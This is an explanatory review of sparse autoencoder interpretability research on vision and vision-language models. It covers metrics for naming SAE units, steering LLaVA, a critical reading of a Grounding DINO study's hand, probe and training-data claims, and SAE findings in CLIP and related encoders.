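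To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the top images of two units and asked which set was more focused on a single concept. The study had 1,000 questions and 71 participants, with three answers per question. The majority agreed with the score on 82.8% of pairs, which were spread evenly over the range of score differences. Agreement was 56.6%, close to chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

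The highest score of any original neuron in the tested CLIP layers was 0.01. In SAEs with no more units than the layer had neurons, the best unit scored between 0.57 and 0.73 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 0.82 and 0.86 for Matryoshka SAEs. With 64 times as many units as neurons, the best score was 1.00. The best score favors larger SAEs because they have more chances to produce one high-scoring unit. Across all units, scores rose until the SAE had four times as many units as neurons and then fell, although the number of high-scoring units kept growing.

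Allowing fewer active units also raised the scores, but it made the SAE's reconstructions less accurate. The SAE reproduced 74.9% of the variance in CLIP's vectors with 50 active units per image, 66.8% with 20, and 31.3% with one.

Part of the gap in scores between neurons and SAE units may come from how the score is calculated. An ordinary neuron is rarely at its minimum, so almost every pair of images gets some weight and the score approaches the average similarity of unrelated images, whereas a sparse unit gives zero weight to most pairs. Pach and colleagues also proposed combining the scores of all units to judge a whole SAE, but Klotz and colleagues found that the average score hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

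The score also depends on how DINOv2 measures similarity. A unit for "three" might respond to three dogs, three cups and three boats, and score poorly despite representing one clear concept. A unit for tennis scenes could score well even if it were misnamed "sports ball".

### Precision and recall for a "wheel" unit

A name is a prediction about which inputs activate the unit. Suppose a researcher labels a unit "wheel" after looking at the 64 boxes that activate it most, then draws a separate sample of 10,000 boxes. COCO has no wheel class, so a person checks each box and finds wheels in 400.

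| Unit's activation | Boxes | Boxes with a wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 64 | 64 |
| Above 1, up to 3 | 86 | 76 |
| Above 0, up to 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 0 | 9,750 | 200 |

The unit is active on 250 boxes, and 200 of them contain a wheel. Its precision is 200/250 = 0.80. It is active on 200 of the 400 boxes with wheels, so its recall is 200/400 = 0.50. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.62

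Someone who saw only the 64 strongest boxes would think the name was perfect. Counting the unit as active only when its activation exceeds 1 raises precision to 0.93 and lowers recall to 0.35.

The errors can suggest a better name. If the 50 boxes without wheels contain plates and clocks, the unit may respond to round objects. If the 200 missed wheels are mostly on cars seen from the front, "wheel seen from the side" might fit better. The researcher also needs a rule for which boxes count as wheels, because a box around a whole bus contains wheels too.

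Meissen and colleagues automated this kind of test and called the results semantic label quality. They used GPT-4.1 instead of a person to check whether the name applies to each image. They treated the unit's activation as the correct answer and the name as the prediction, which swaps precision and recall. For known face attributes, the generated names had an average F1 of 85.2%, compared with 88.2% for the correct names.

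Their test uses up to 100 images that activate the unit and up to 100 that don't, which can hide cases the unit misses. In the wheel example, 80 of 100 active boxes would contain a wheel, but only about 2 of 100 inactive boxes would, because wheels are rare among the 9,750 inactive boxes. Even a perfect judge would report an F1 of about 0.88, although the unit misses half of all wheels.

A wrong name can also score well if its concept often occurs together with the right one. Under simplifying assumptions, Meissen and colleagues show that the measured F1 is about c × φ, where φ is how well the unit tracks its true concept and c is how often the true and proposed concepts occur together. If a unit tracks road vehicles with φ = 0.95, and c is 0.85 for vehicles and wheels, the name "wheel" gets an F1 of 0.81. A unit that tracked wheels moderately well could get the same F1.

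### Removing the object from the image

One way to separate a concept from things that occur with it is to change only the concept. Klotz and colleagues did this for SAEs trained on whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. They first matched units to human labels, using COCO's 80 object classes and 312 bird attributes, such as bill shape.

Several units can share a label, because an SAE may split one concept among them. The procedure picks the unit that best fits the label, sets aside the labelled images on which it is active, and looks for another unit that fits the rest. It usually stops after three units and counts the concept as present if any of them is active. Suppose a second unit in the wheel example finds 120 of the missed wheels and adds 20 false alarms. Together they would have a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.81. In the experiments, groups of units consistently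 matched labels better than single units.

Next, they used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differed in one respect. In 2,534 pairs based on COCO, the edit removed all instances of one class, such as umbrellas. In 2,933 pairs of bird images, it changed one attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one. Units matched to a removed concept should become inactive, and those matched to an added concept should become active. The test score is the average change for added concepts minus the average change for removed concepts. If the "umbrella" units are active in 80 of 100 original images and in 30 of the edited ones, the score for those pairs is 0.5.

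A good match to the labels did not guarantee a good response to the edits. For SAEs trained on CLIP vectors of COCO images, the match improved as the number of units grew, but the response to edits eventually got worse for three of the four SAE types. Across these SAEs, the two scores were almost uncorrelated when groups of units shared a label, and negatively correlated for single units. On the bird images, the correlation was positive. Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size, with 16 to 32 active units per image.

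An automatic check approved 2,504 of the COCO pairs, but people then rejected 36% of those, mostly because the edit had left part of the object in the image. Units matched to concepts that the edit should have left alone also changed, in about 12% of cases for COCO and 21% for birds.

The COCO pairs would be a natural test for units in Grounding DINO because researchers often prompt the detector with the same classes. Removing an umbrella from an image would also remove the query that detected it, so a researcher might compare the unit's strongest activation across all 900 queries before and after the edit.

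### Cases that a unit misses

Top examples also show little about when a unit fails to respond. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this for SAEs trained on language models in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a unit and asked for 10 similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the unit. It resembles recall, but a badly worded name cannot lower it because the method doesn't use a name.

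In one large SAE, 1,347 of the examined units had descriptions that predicted their activations very well. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Poor generated texts probably didn't cause these low scores. When people compared texts that had failed to activate a unit with texts that did activate it, they rated 79% of the failures as indistinguishable from the activating texts. They gave the same rating to 83% of other texts that did activate the unit.

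Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 units to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. One known cause is that a specific unit activates instead of a general one in some cases where the general one should, a problem Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce. An image generator could produce new pictures of wheels to measure the sensitivity of a detector's "wheel" unit. However, small differences in size or angle might affect a detector more than differences in wording affect a language model.

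### Comparing a unit's name with its effect

A name that describes a unit's inputs may also predict the effect of changing the unit. Pach and colleagues tested this in LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They inserted an SAE after CLIP's image encoder, set one unit to a chosen value for every patch, and passed the altered vectors to the language model. As they raised the value of a "pencil" unit, LLaVA's output gradually changed from a love poem to a poem about pencils. When they set a "knife" unit to negative values, LLaVA first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still mentioned the strawberries beside them.

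A larger test used 100 units and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the outputs. The SAE was compared with difference in means, a common method that takes the average activation for inputs with a concept and subtracts the average for inputs without it.

| Result | SAE unit | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Added concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Answer still follows the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
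| Suppressed concept disappears | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content remains | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The SAE's main advantage was disturbing the rest of the answer less. But when Pach and colleagues raised a unit's activation, the concept suggested by its top images appeared in fewer than half of the outputs. Some units that reliably detect a concept had no clear effect on the output, and others had a broader effect than their names suggest. For example, a unit for golden retrievers could make LLaVA write about dogs of any kind, possibly because the language model does not distinguish breeds as finely as the image encoder does.

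## What did the study of Grounding DINO find?

Nandigramwar and colleagues found units in Grounding DINO that seem to respond to animals, parts of objects, people playing outdoors, and hands. They also compared the accuracy of several detectors and used linear probes to follow class and position information through the decoder layers. They published this work in July 2025 for an interpretability workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference.

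### How accurate the detector was

The study used the smaller version of Grounding DINO. This version reached 48.5 AP on COCO, the best result of the four vision-language models tested, compared with 58.3 for a DINO detector fine-tuned on COCO. On LVIS, Nandigramwar and colleagues measured 14.2 AP for Grounding DINO, 20.8 for fine-tuned DINO, and 25.5 for GenerateU.

Average recall helps explain the gap on COCO. It is the share of labelled objects for which the detector proposes a good enough box of the right class, averaged over classes and IoU thresholds. Grounding DINO scored 77.2 and fine-tuned DINO 78.6, so they found almost the same share of objects. Grounding DINO's lower AP must therefore come mostly from wrong boxes that outrank right ones. A confident "knife" box on an empty hand would be one such error.

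The LVIS figure is surprisingly low, since Liu and colleagues reported 27.4 AP for a model of the same size on a smaller LVIS validation set. The difference may come from the images or from how each group handled more than a thousand class names with prompts limited to 256 text tokens. Scores for models that generate text are even less certain, because they depend on how the evaluator matches the generated text to the dataset's classes. Nandigramwar and colleagues scored the same GenerateU predictions on a small COCO subset and got 44.5 AP when they used CLIP's text encoder for matching and 27.7 when they used BERT.

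These are 2025 measurements of a 2023 model. *Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models* (2025) reports that its successor, Grounding DINO 1.5, reaches 54.3 AP on COCO and 55.7 on the smaller LVIS set.

### What the units responded to

Nandigramwar and colleagues present four groups of examples from the units they named at layer 4. They note that the examples cover only some of the concepts and include only some of the 64 strongest boxes for each concept.

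The first group shows animals. This name is the easiest to check, because COCO already has labeled boxes for ten animal classes. A researcher could use them to compute the precision and recall of an "animal" unit on the whole validation set, and to see whether the unit covers all ten classes or mainly large animals standing on grass. The paper does not report the unit's precision or recall.

The second group shows parts of objects, and Nandigramwar and colleagues label it "Legs" in their workshop poster. Detectors sometimes draw boxes around parts. In their evaluation, they tried to deal with wheels that a model had labelled as cars by adding prompts such as "parts of a car", but GenerateU's AP barely changed, from 44.6 to 44.5.

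A "legs" unit may instead track incomplete boxes, meaning boxes that cover only part of an object. A detector has to give a low score to a box that covers only the lower half of a person, because a better box covers the whole person. A unit that tracked incomplete boxes would help with this, and its strongest examples could easily show mostly legs. If the unit were also active on boxes that cover only a head and shoulders, "incomplete box" would be the better name.

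The paper describes the third group as people playing "in the ground", presumably meaning on a playing field, while the poster calls it "Outdoor Activities". These names are not equivalent, since someone walking a dog in a park is doing an outdoor activity but is not playing on a field. The same researchers used both names, which shows that a set of top examples can fit more than one concept. The unit could also respond to something simpler, such as a standing figure against a plain green background.

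The fourth group shows hands.

Nandigramwar and colleagues write that they found "several meaningful concepts" but do not say how many units they examined or how many had no clear meaning. An SAE on these vectors could easily have 2,000 units, so a few could have clear meanings even if most do not.

The paper also does not compare the SAE's directions with the detector's 256 original neurons. For some of those neurons, the 64 strongest boxes might also form a coherent set, especially in a dataset with so many photographs of people. The examples show that an SAE trained on a detector's queries can learn some directions that look meaningful to a person, but not how common such directions are or how much clearer they are than single neurons.

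### Hands, knives and phones

The hand unit was strongly active on boxes that contained hands. For many of these boxes, the detector predicted an object that people often hold, such as a knife or a cell phone. Nandigramwar and colleagues report that it did this even when the object was absent or hard to see.

They conclude that the detector "might, in some cases" rely on a hand as a shortcut instead of recognising the object itself. In their poster, they say more definitely that such concepts are responsible for hidden failures of the model and can be used to correct those failures. Neither the paper nor the poster reports an experiment that changed the unit and measured the effect on the knife or phone predictions.

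The observation would be more informative if Nandigramwar and colleagues had given the share of the 64 boxes with a wrong prediction and separated absent objects from ambiguous ones. If no knife is present, "knife" is an error, but if a hand hides most of a knife, "knife" may be the right answer, and using the hand as a clue would be sensible.

The study also lacks a comparison group. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 boxes that show an empty hand, and the unit is active on 600 of them. If the detector predicts a knife on 60 of those 600 and on 40 of the other 400, the error rate is 10% in both groups, and the unit has no connection with the error. If the counts are instead 90 and 10, the rates are 15% and 2.5%, and the connection is worth investigating. A researcher who looks only at the boxes where the unit is most active can't tell these cases apart.

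COCO's list of classes may be part of the explanation, since it includes "knife" and "cell phone" but not "hand". If the prompt contained only COCO's names, a query centred on a hand had no correct word to match except perhaps "person", and "knife" could have ranked highest among the other words even with a very low score. Most queries end as background or duplicates, so many top-ranked words mean little. The description of the hand unit does not include the scores, so it is unclear whether "knife" was a false detection, as it would be at 0.6, or had no practical effect, as at 0.05.

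Adding "hand" to the prompt would be a simple first check. Grounding DINO scores each word separately, so a high score for "hand" would not automatically lower the score for "knife". If the knife score stayed high, the missing class name would not explain the error. Testing whether the detector uses hands as a shortcut would require changing the image or the unit.

### Had the detector been trained on parts and activities?

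Nandigramwar and colleagues find it notable that units for parts and activities appeared although "this supervision was not present in the training dataset". That would mean the detector developed these concepts without anyone labelling them, but the records of its training data do not support the claim.

In its public recordings, Intel Labs used a version of the smaller Grounding DINO whose file name ends in "ogc". The letters appear to stand for Objects365, GoldG and Cap4M, the three training sources that Liu and colleagues list for the most extensively trained small model. Objects365 is a conventional detection dataset, with boxes and class names. The other two pair boxes with phrases from captions.

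*Grounded Language-Image Pre-training* (2021), which introduced the detector GLIP, describes both GoldG and Cap4M. GoldG has 0.8 million human-annotated examples from Flickr30K, Visual Genome and GQA. The annotations came from a collection assembled for another detector in *MDETR* (2021), which joined phrases about the same image into longer texts and kept each phrase linked to its box. Cap4M has 4 million images with captions from the web, and an earlier version of GLIP generated its boxes.

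The labelled phrases included some about body parts. *Flickr30k Entities* (Plummer, Wang and colleagues, 2015) is a dataset in which people drew boxes around the things mentioned in the captions of 31,783 photographs. Body parts had their own category, with 12,809 sets of mentions and an average of 1.42 boxes per set, or about 18,000 boxes. The captions of 28% of the images mentioned at least one body part. Phrases about body parts needed boxes so often that annotators skipped the step of deciding whether to draw one.

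Grounding DINO can learn to detect a part, such as a hand, from direct supervision. When a caption mentions a hand and the data include a box for it, the model learns to match that box with the word "hand".

The case is less clear for activities. Plummer and colleagues told annotators not to draw boxes for actions or events, so "a trick" and "parade" have none. But a phrase such as "football players" does get boxes, one for each player who can be told apart. *Visual Genome* (2016) reports an average of 42 region descriptions per image, each with its own box, such as "A man swings the racquet". The dataset also has many sports photographs, and its most common categories for a whole image are "ski", "ballplayer" and "racket", in that order. The detector therefore saw many boxes around people playing sports, with text describing what they were doing.

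The claim is wrong for the training data as a whole, though it may be correct for the fixed class names in Objects365. The units for parts and sports could simply reflect phrases that the detector learned to match. So could the hand unit, since "holding" is one of the most common relationships in Visual Genome, and its region descriptions often mention both a person and the object they are holding.

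A variant of the small model that Liu and colleagues trained on Objects365 alone could help settle the question. It reached 46.7 AP on COCO, compared with 48.4 for the version trained on all three sources. If an SAE trained on that variant had similar units for legs and players, captions could not be the reason for them, although the text encoder would still bring in what BERT had learned from ordinary text.

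### What the probes found at each layer

The SAE results come from one layer. To see how the query vectors change through the decoder, Nandigramwar and colleagues trained two linear probes at each layer of both Grounding DINO and DINO (the detector, not the DINOv2 image encoder). The poster plots results for COCO and two street-scene datasets, EuroCity Persons and BDD100k.

Let z be a query's vector of 256 numbers at some layer. The two probes compute:

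class scores = W₁z + b₁

box = W₂z + b₂

For COCO's 80 classes, W₁ has 80 rows of 256 weights, or 20,480 in total. W₂ has 1,024 weights in four rows, one for each box coordinate. Training adjusts only the probes, not the detector. The class probe uses cross-entropy, which penalises assigning low probability to the target class. The box probe's loss grows with the square of small coordinate errors and in proportion to large ones.

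Nandigramwar and colleagues call their probes approximation probes because they learn to reproduce the detector's own predictions instead of human labels, which probes usually learn from. High accuracy at layer 3, for instance, would mean that a linear probe on that layer can already approximate the detector's predictions. They report accuracy as AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. AP needs both a class and a box, so each probe presumably supplied one and the detector supplied the other, but they do not specify this.

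In both detectors, the box probes were less accurate in the first layers than at the end. Their accuracy fell further in the middle layers, then rose steeply to its final level. The accuracy of the class probes clearly dipped only on datasets with many classes. Nandigramwar and colleagues suggest that when there are few classes, they are distinctive enough without a complex transformation.

They divide this course into three phases. In extraction, the first layers collect general features of the image. In reorganisation, the middle layers convert these into features specific to the task, and probe accuracy drops. In refinement, the last layers improve the result. They call the turning point a phase transition, and argue that it is fundamental to networks that learn hierarchical features. Because both detectors show this transition, they conclude that vision-language detectors find objects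 in much the same way as vision-only ones, and that their ability to handle new class names comes from aligning image and text vectors.

The comparison is too narrow to show that the pattern is universal. Grounding DINO's decoder layers differ from DINO's only by the step in which queries attend to the text, so one would expect similar curves. A detector with a different design, such as Florence 2, which outputs its boxes as text, would be a much stronger test.

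### Does the dip mean that information is lost?

Nandigramwar and colleagues explain the dip using the information bottleneck principle, which says that a network gradually discards details of its input while keeping what it needs to produce the answer. They propose that the information a layer holds about the correct answer temporarily falls during reorganisation. The probes can't establish this, because they detect only information that a linear model can extract.

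Suppose the two-number activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both stand for a dog, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both stand for a cup. No straight line separates the dogs from the cups, so a linear probe will make mistakes. Yet the activation identifies the object perfectly, because the product of the two numbers is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cup. If the next layer computed this product, a linear probe on that layer would succeed, although no information had been added.

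Results from a related detector suggest that the detectors' own predictions may not get worse in the middle layers. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced DETR, the model from which DINO and Grounding DINO descend. DETR also has six decoder layers and vectors of 256 numbers. Its training applies a loss after every layer, so its output heads can make predictions from each one. The AP of these predictions rose after every layer, by a total of 8.2 points from the first to the last.

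*DINO* (2022) also reports that cutting DINO's decoder from six layers to two lowered AP by only 3.0. This is weaker evidence because the smaller detector was trained to complete detection in two layers, which a six-layer detector doesn't need to do.

Box accuracy could also dip because these detectors store each box's current position separately from the query's vector. In the refinement method of *Deformable DETR* (2020), each decoder layer predicts a correction to the previous layer's box, and Grounding DINO also carries a box alongside each query's vector. If the centre of a box is halfway across the image and should move right by 2% of the image's width, the vector needs to represent only that shift, because the box already stores the current position. A box probe, however, has to recover the full position from the vector alone. This could explain why the probe's accuracy is low in some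 layers, but it doesn't by itself explain why accuracy recovers at the end.

The box probe is also weaker than the detector's own box head. In Deformable DETR, that head is a three-layer network, which can detect patterns that a linear probe misses. The class head there is a single linear layer. If DINO's class predictions improve at every layer, as DETR's do, a linear probe could in principle match them, so a lack of linear readability would not explain a dip in class accuracy, but the way the probe was trained might. AP depends on how well scores rank boxes across the whole dataset, so a probe that usually picks the right class can still have a low AP if it gives high scores to background queries.

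Grounding DINO compares each query with word vectors that differ from image to image. A class probe applies the same weights to every image, so it can only approximate this comparison. The probe's accuracy could vary between layers simply because the word vectors matter more in some layers than in others.

The accuracy measure may also make gradual changes look abrupt. When a predicted box has the right size but is shifted sideways, its IoU falls below 0.5 once the shift exceeds a third of its width. For a pedestrian 30 pixels wide in an image 2,000 pixels wide, that shift is 10 pixels, or 0.5% of the image's width. A small average improvement in the coordinates could therefore move many boxes across the threshold at once. Reporting the average coordinate error alongside AP would show how sharp the transition is.

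The rise in the last layers could partly reflect the removal of duplicate predictions. In DETR, several queries often predict the same object after the first decoder layer. A standard filter that deletes overlapping boxes improves AP after that layer but slightly lowers it in the last layers, where interactions between queries have already removed most duplicates. A probe trained to match the detector's final predictions would have trouble in an early layer, which may not yet contain information about which of several good queries will keep its high score.

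Nandigramwar and colleagues support their reading with a theorem that a network made only of linear layers cannot compress its input. But a linear layer can discard information, for example by keeping the first of two numbers and dropping the second. The theorem therefore does not show that phase transitions are fundamental to hierarchical learning. The dip may still be real, and "reorganisation" could be a fair description if it means that information changes form without being lost. A researcher could test this by applying the detector's own heads at every layer and comparing the results with those of the linear probes and a small non-linear probe. If only the linear probes' results dipped, a change of form would be the better explanation.

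The answer also affects how to interpret the SAE, which likewise represents each vector as a sum of directions. If layer 4 is near the dip, some of the detector's information may be in a form that the SAE can't represent with a single unit. SAEs trained at all six layers would show whether class units become scarcer where the probes do worse. Nandigramwar and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from the decoder but describe only units from layer 4.

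### Sparse autoencoders on other detectors

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar study of another complete detector, such as DETR or the open-vocabulary models OWLv2 and YOLO-World. Intel Labs' public recordings of activations include DETR and DINO, but only for about 100 COCO images each. This gives only around 90,000 vectors per layer for DINO, so anyone training an SAE on it would probably have to record the activations again.

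*Action Atlas*, a later public release of SAEs, comes close. It covers X-VLA, which turns images and instructions into robot movements and is built on the vision-language model Florence-Large. The release includes TopK SAEs for 24 layers and specifies 64 active units and an expansion factor of 8, which gives 8,192 units for vectors of 1,024 numbers. However, X-VLA outputs actions, so the SAE units do not belong to boxes that a researcher could inspect.

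*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which is closer in subject to the hand unit, investigates false alarms in a vision-language model that judges whether construction workers are in danger of being struck by machinery. The study trained TopK SAEs on activations from four layers and from the projector, which passes image information to the language model. It then ranked the units by how well their activations separated examples with and without a label, such as "worker" or "excavator", and tested them on held-out data. The same procedure would suit Grounding DINO's hand unit. COCO already has boxes for knives and cell phones, so only the hands would need new labels.

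## What have sparse autoencoders found in other vision-language models?

Most of the evidence about what SAEs find in images comes from models that do not output boxes, such as image encoders and models that give text answers to questions about an image. SAEs trained on many of these models have units for parts, objects and scenes like those that Nandigramwar and colleagues named. Only some of these findings should carry over to a detector, because its activations belong to queries instead of patches and its training depends on accurate positions.

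### Concepts with a place in the image

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE called PatchSAE on CLIP's image encoder. The encoder divides a photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each patch, plus one for the whole image. PatchSAE takes all of these vectors from layer 11 of 12. It has 49,152 units, of which about 149 are active per vector. Its training images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes.

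Because each vector belongs to a patch, a researcher can display a unit's activation as a map over the image. In two pictures of hens in different styles, the same unit was active on both birds, while other units were active on yellow areas or a net. Other units responded to dogs' noses or the printed word "milk". Some were active both on pictures of a thing, such as a tooth, and on its written name. Units that were rarely and weakly active often had no recognisable meaning.

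Lim and colleagues also trained SAEs at layers 2, 5 and 8. For an image patch showing the Golden Gate Bridge, the most active units at layer 11 responded to the bridge, and those at layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape. The units at layer 2 were harder to interpret and seemed to depend on the patch alone.

To check whether CLIP uses these units, Lim and colleagues replaced the layer's vectors with PatchSAE's reconstructions and had CLIP classify ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 68.3% with the original vectors, 64.8% with the reconstructions, and 0.1% (chance) with every unit set to zero. Removing the units most often active for a class lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of random units. Keeping only the units most often active for the correct class raised accuracy, but this is weaker evidence because choosing them requires knowing the answer.

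Sparse autoencoders should find similar kinds of object and part in a detector, which has to distinguish many of the same things. The maps carry over less directly, because a researcher could draw them for Grounding DINO's image tokens, but a query has only its box.

### What changes when a model is adapted

Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE to compare CLIP before and after adaptation with MaPLe on 11 datasets. MaPLe adapts CLIP to a specialised task by adding a few trained vectors to its inputs, leaving its weights unchanged.

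On photographs of flowers, adaptation raised accuracy from 56.3% to 88.1% on the classes used for training, but the most active units barely changed. On average, 10.8 units per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, and only 0.01 per class became highly active. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly links existing concepts to the right class names. Accuracy on flower classes left out of the adaptation fell slightly, from 69.3% to 68.4%, which fits this explanation.

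Satellite photographs were the main exception. On average, 6.9 units per class stayed highly active, 4.1 became highly active, and 0.5 stopped being highly active. Accuracy on the training classes rose from 42.6% to 73.1%. Some of the newly active units were specific to the class.

The method could miss new concepts, because PatchSAE can describe the adapted model only with directions it learned from the original one. Lim and colleagues got similar results when they repeated part of the analysis with an SAE trained on an adapted model, but they had adapted that model to ImageNet, which was also PatchSAE's training data. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* examines LoRA, which does change a model's weights, by adding small trained matrices to them. SAEs trained on the original CLIP became unreliable as the new images grew less like ImageNet. Reconstruction error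 rose, CLIP became less accurate when it used the reconstructions, and units matched classes less well.

An SAE trained on the original Grounding DINO may therefore not work after the detector is fine-tuned on X-rays or aerial photographs. A minimum check would be to measure the SAE's reconstruction error on the fine-tuned detector's activations.

### Local and image-wide units

A unit that seems to respond to dogs might depend on a patch of fur or on the whole scene. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) measured this by cropping the same photograph twice, shifting the second crop by one patch. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their positions and surroundings differ slightly. A unit that depends on local content should stay active at the same place in the photograph.

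For each unit, Ro and colleagues took the five images that activated it most. They compared the unit's two activation maps over the shared patches using the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that activation would have to move to turn one map into the other. Dividing by the diagonal of the shared area gives the contextual dependency score:

CDS = average earth mover's distance / diagonal

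For CLIP's smaller encoder, the shared area is 13 × 13 patches, with a diagonal of about 18.4. The score is 0.05 if all of a unit's activation moves by one patch, and 0.27 if it moves by five. Ro and colleagues set the boundary between local and image-wide units at 0.14 for this encoder, where the distribution of scores had a gap.

They trained BatchTopK SAEs on ImageNet activations from the last layer of three CLIP encoders, with an average of 30 active units per patch. The SAEs had 24,576 units for the smaller encoder and 32,768 for the two larger ones. To test what each group of units contributes, they subtracted its part of the reconstruction from the patch vectors and trained a linear probe on the remainder. One task was segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The scores below are the average IoU between predicted and true regions, in percent.

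| CLIP encoder | Local units | Image-wide units | All information | Without image-wide units | Without local units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 17,329 | 7,247 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| L/14 | 27,887 | 4,881 | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| L/14, larger images | 22,323 | 10,445 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

Removing the local units also worsened depth estimates in all three encoders. The effect on whole-image classification was less consistent. In the encoder for larger images, removing the local units raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%.

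There are two to six times as many local units as image-wide ones, and the local units account for most of the activation on ordinary patches. Removing them therefore takes away far more of each vector, which could explain part of the drop. Removing random units with the same total activation would be a fairer comparison. Still, Ro and colleagues found the same pattern for segmentation and depth in three other encoders, including DINOv2, which learns from images without text.

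Local units should be at least as important in a detector, since detection also depends on where things are. The image-wide units are less certain to carry over. In CLIP, they are active mainly on a few patches with unusually long vectors, often in plain background, where the encoder appears to store information about the whole image. A detector's query can collect such information through attention, so these patches may be unnecessary there. The shifted-crop test would be easy to adapt by checking whether a unit stays active on the query for the same object when the crop moves slightly.

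### From curves to objects

Most SAE studies of images look only at late layers. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), trained TopK SAEs throughout three encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained to classify images. They used ImageNet and sized each SAE to leave less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Some SAEs had at least 3,000 units. People then described and categorised 200 units per layer, 6,600 in total.

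Early layers had many units for colours, lines and textures, and later layers had more for objects and their parts. An early unit for L-shaped corners was active only if the corner fell within a single patch. A layer 5 unit was active on the foreheads of many different animals. In blind ratings, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found units easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. Units in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some responded to the gap between two objects or to the vanishing point of a scene.

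Kim and colleagues tested curve units on artificial images, varying the curve's angle and curvature. Each unit in the second layer responded to a particular range of angles, and together the units covered all angles. This is stronger evidence than a set of similar photographs, because only the curve changes from image to image.

To find units for position, they measured how well a patch's location predicts whether a unit is active. Some units in early layers responded to one row, one column or even one patch, whatever the image showed. Units in deeper layers covered broader areas, and one was active on the left side of objects. Units like this would be useful in a detector, which has to place the edges of a box. But someone naming the detector's units could mistake a position unit for one that responds to content, since boxes on the left of an image may happen to show similar things.

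Kim and colleagues then linked units in neighbouring layers to trace how the encoder reaches a classification. They call the resulting network a residual replacement model, because SAE units stand in for the residual stream at each layer. The importance of a link from unit u to a later unit d is approximately:

importance = (effect of d on the class score) × (effect of u on d) × (u − its median)

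One link in the classifier runs from a "wheel" unit to a "freight car" unit. Suppose the wheel unit is 3 above its median, each increase of 1 in the wheel unit raises the freight car unit by 0.5, and each increase of 1 in the freight car unit raises the class score by 2. The link's importance is then 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. Kim and colleagues keep the units with the most important links at each layer. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the units they kept in the first six layers responded mainly to green. Later layers had units for round shapes, then for round fruit, and finally one for Granny Smith apples.

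A good selection of units should reproduce most of the encoder's original class score. Averaged over selections of different sizes, the units reproduced 94.1% of the score in the classifier, 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP. Neurons selected by the same method reproduced 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4%, respectively.

The links also exposed cues that the classifier should not need, such as graffiti for freight cars and tennis courts or players for rackets. For each of seven classes, Kim and colleagues removed one unit linked to such a cue. The classifier's score for telling the real object from the cue alone rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

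A similar analysis could show which earlier units contribute to a detector's "knife" score. Kim and colleagues average each unit over all patches, but averaging over a detector's 900 queries would combine queries for different objects, such as the dog and the bread. The analysis would therefore have to follow one query at a time. It would also have to include the image and text tokens that each decoder layer uses.

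### Pairs of units for images and text

The Kempner Institute study found that SAEs rarely learn one unit for a concept in both images and text, such as a "banana" unit that is active for both photographs of bananas and captions about them, even though CLIP gives an image and its caption similar vectors. The study trained BatchTopK SAEs with 4,096 units on the final output vectors of four models, CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, using 600,000 vectors from COCO images and captions.

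For each unit, the study computed a modality score:

modality score = mean activation on images / (mean activation on images + mean activation on text)

A unit active only on images scores 1, and one active only on text scores 0. In all four models, most units scored close to 0 or 1. The split was even clearer among the strongest units. These matter most, since 512 of SigLIP2's 4,096 units accounted for about 99% of all activation.

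But many of these one-sided units have directions that hardly distinguish images from text. The Kempner Institute attributes their one-sidedness to the SAE's cut-off. For example, if photographs of bananas score around 0.9 on a unit, captions about bananas score around 1.1, and the cut-off is 1, the unit will be active only for the captions, even though the scores are close.

The study uses a bridge score to find pairs of units that connect the two sides. Let zᵢ be the activation of unit i for an image, wⱼ the activation of unit j for its caption, and dᵢ and dⱼ the units' directions. Then:

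bridge score = average of (zᵢ × wⱼ) × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The average is over matching image-caption pairs. The score is high when the two units tend to be active for the same pairs and their directions are similar. For example, suppose a photograph unit for bananas has activations of 2, 1, 0 and 0 on four images, and a caption unit for bananas has activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 on their captions. The average product is 0.75. If their directions have a dot product of 0.6, the bridge score is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. A caption unit for kitchens with activations of 1, 0, 1 and 0 has an average product of 0.5 with the same photograph unit. If the dot product is 0.1, the bridge score is 0.05.

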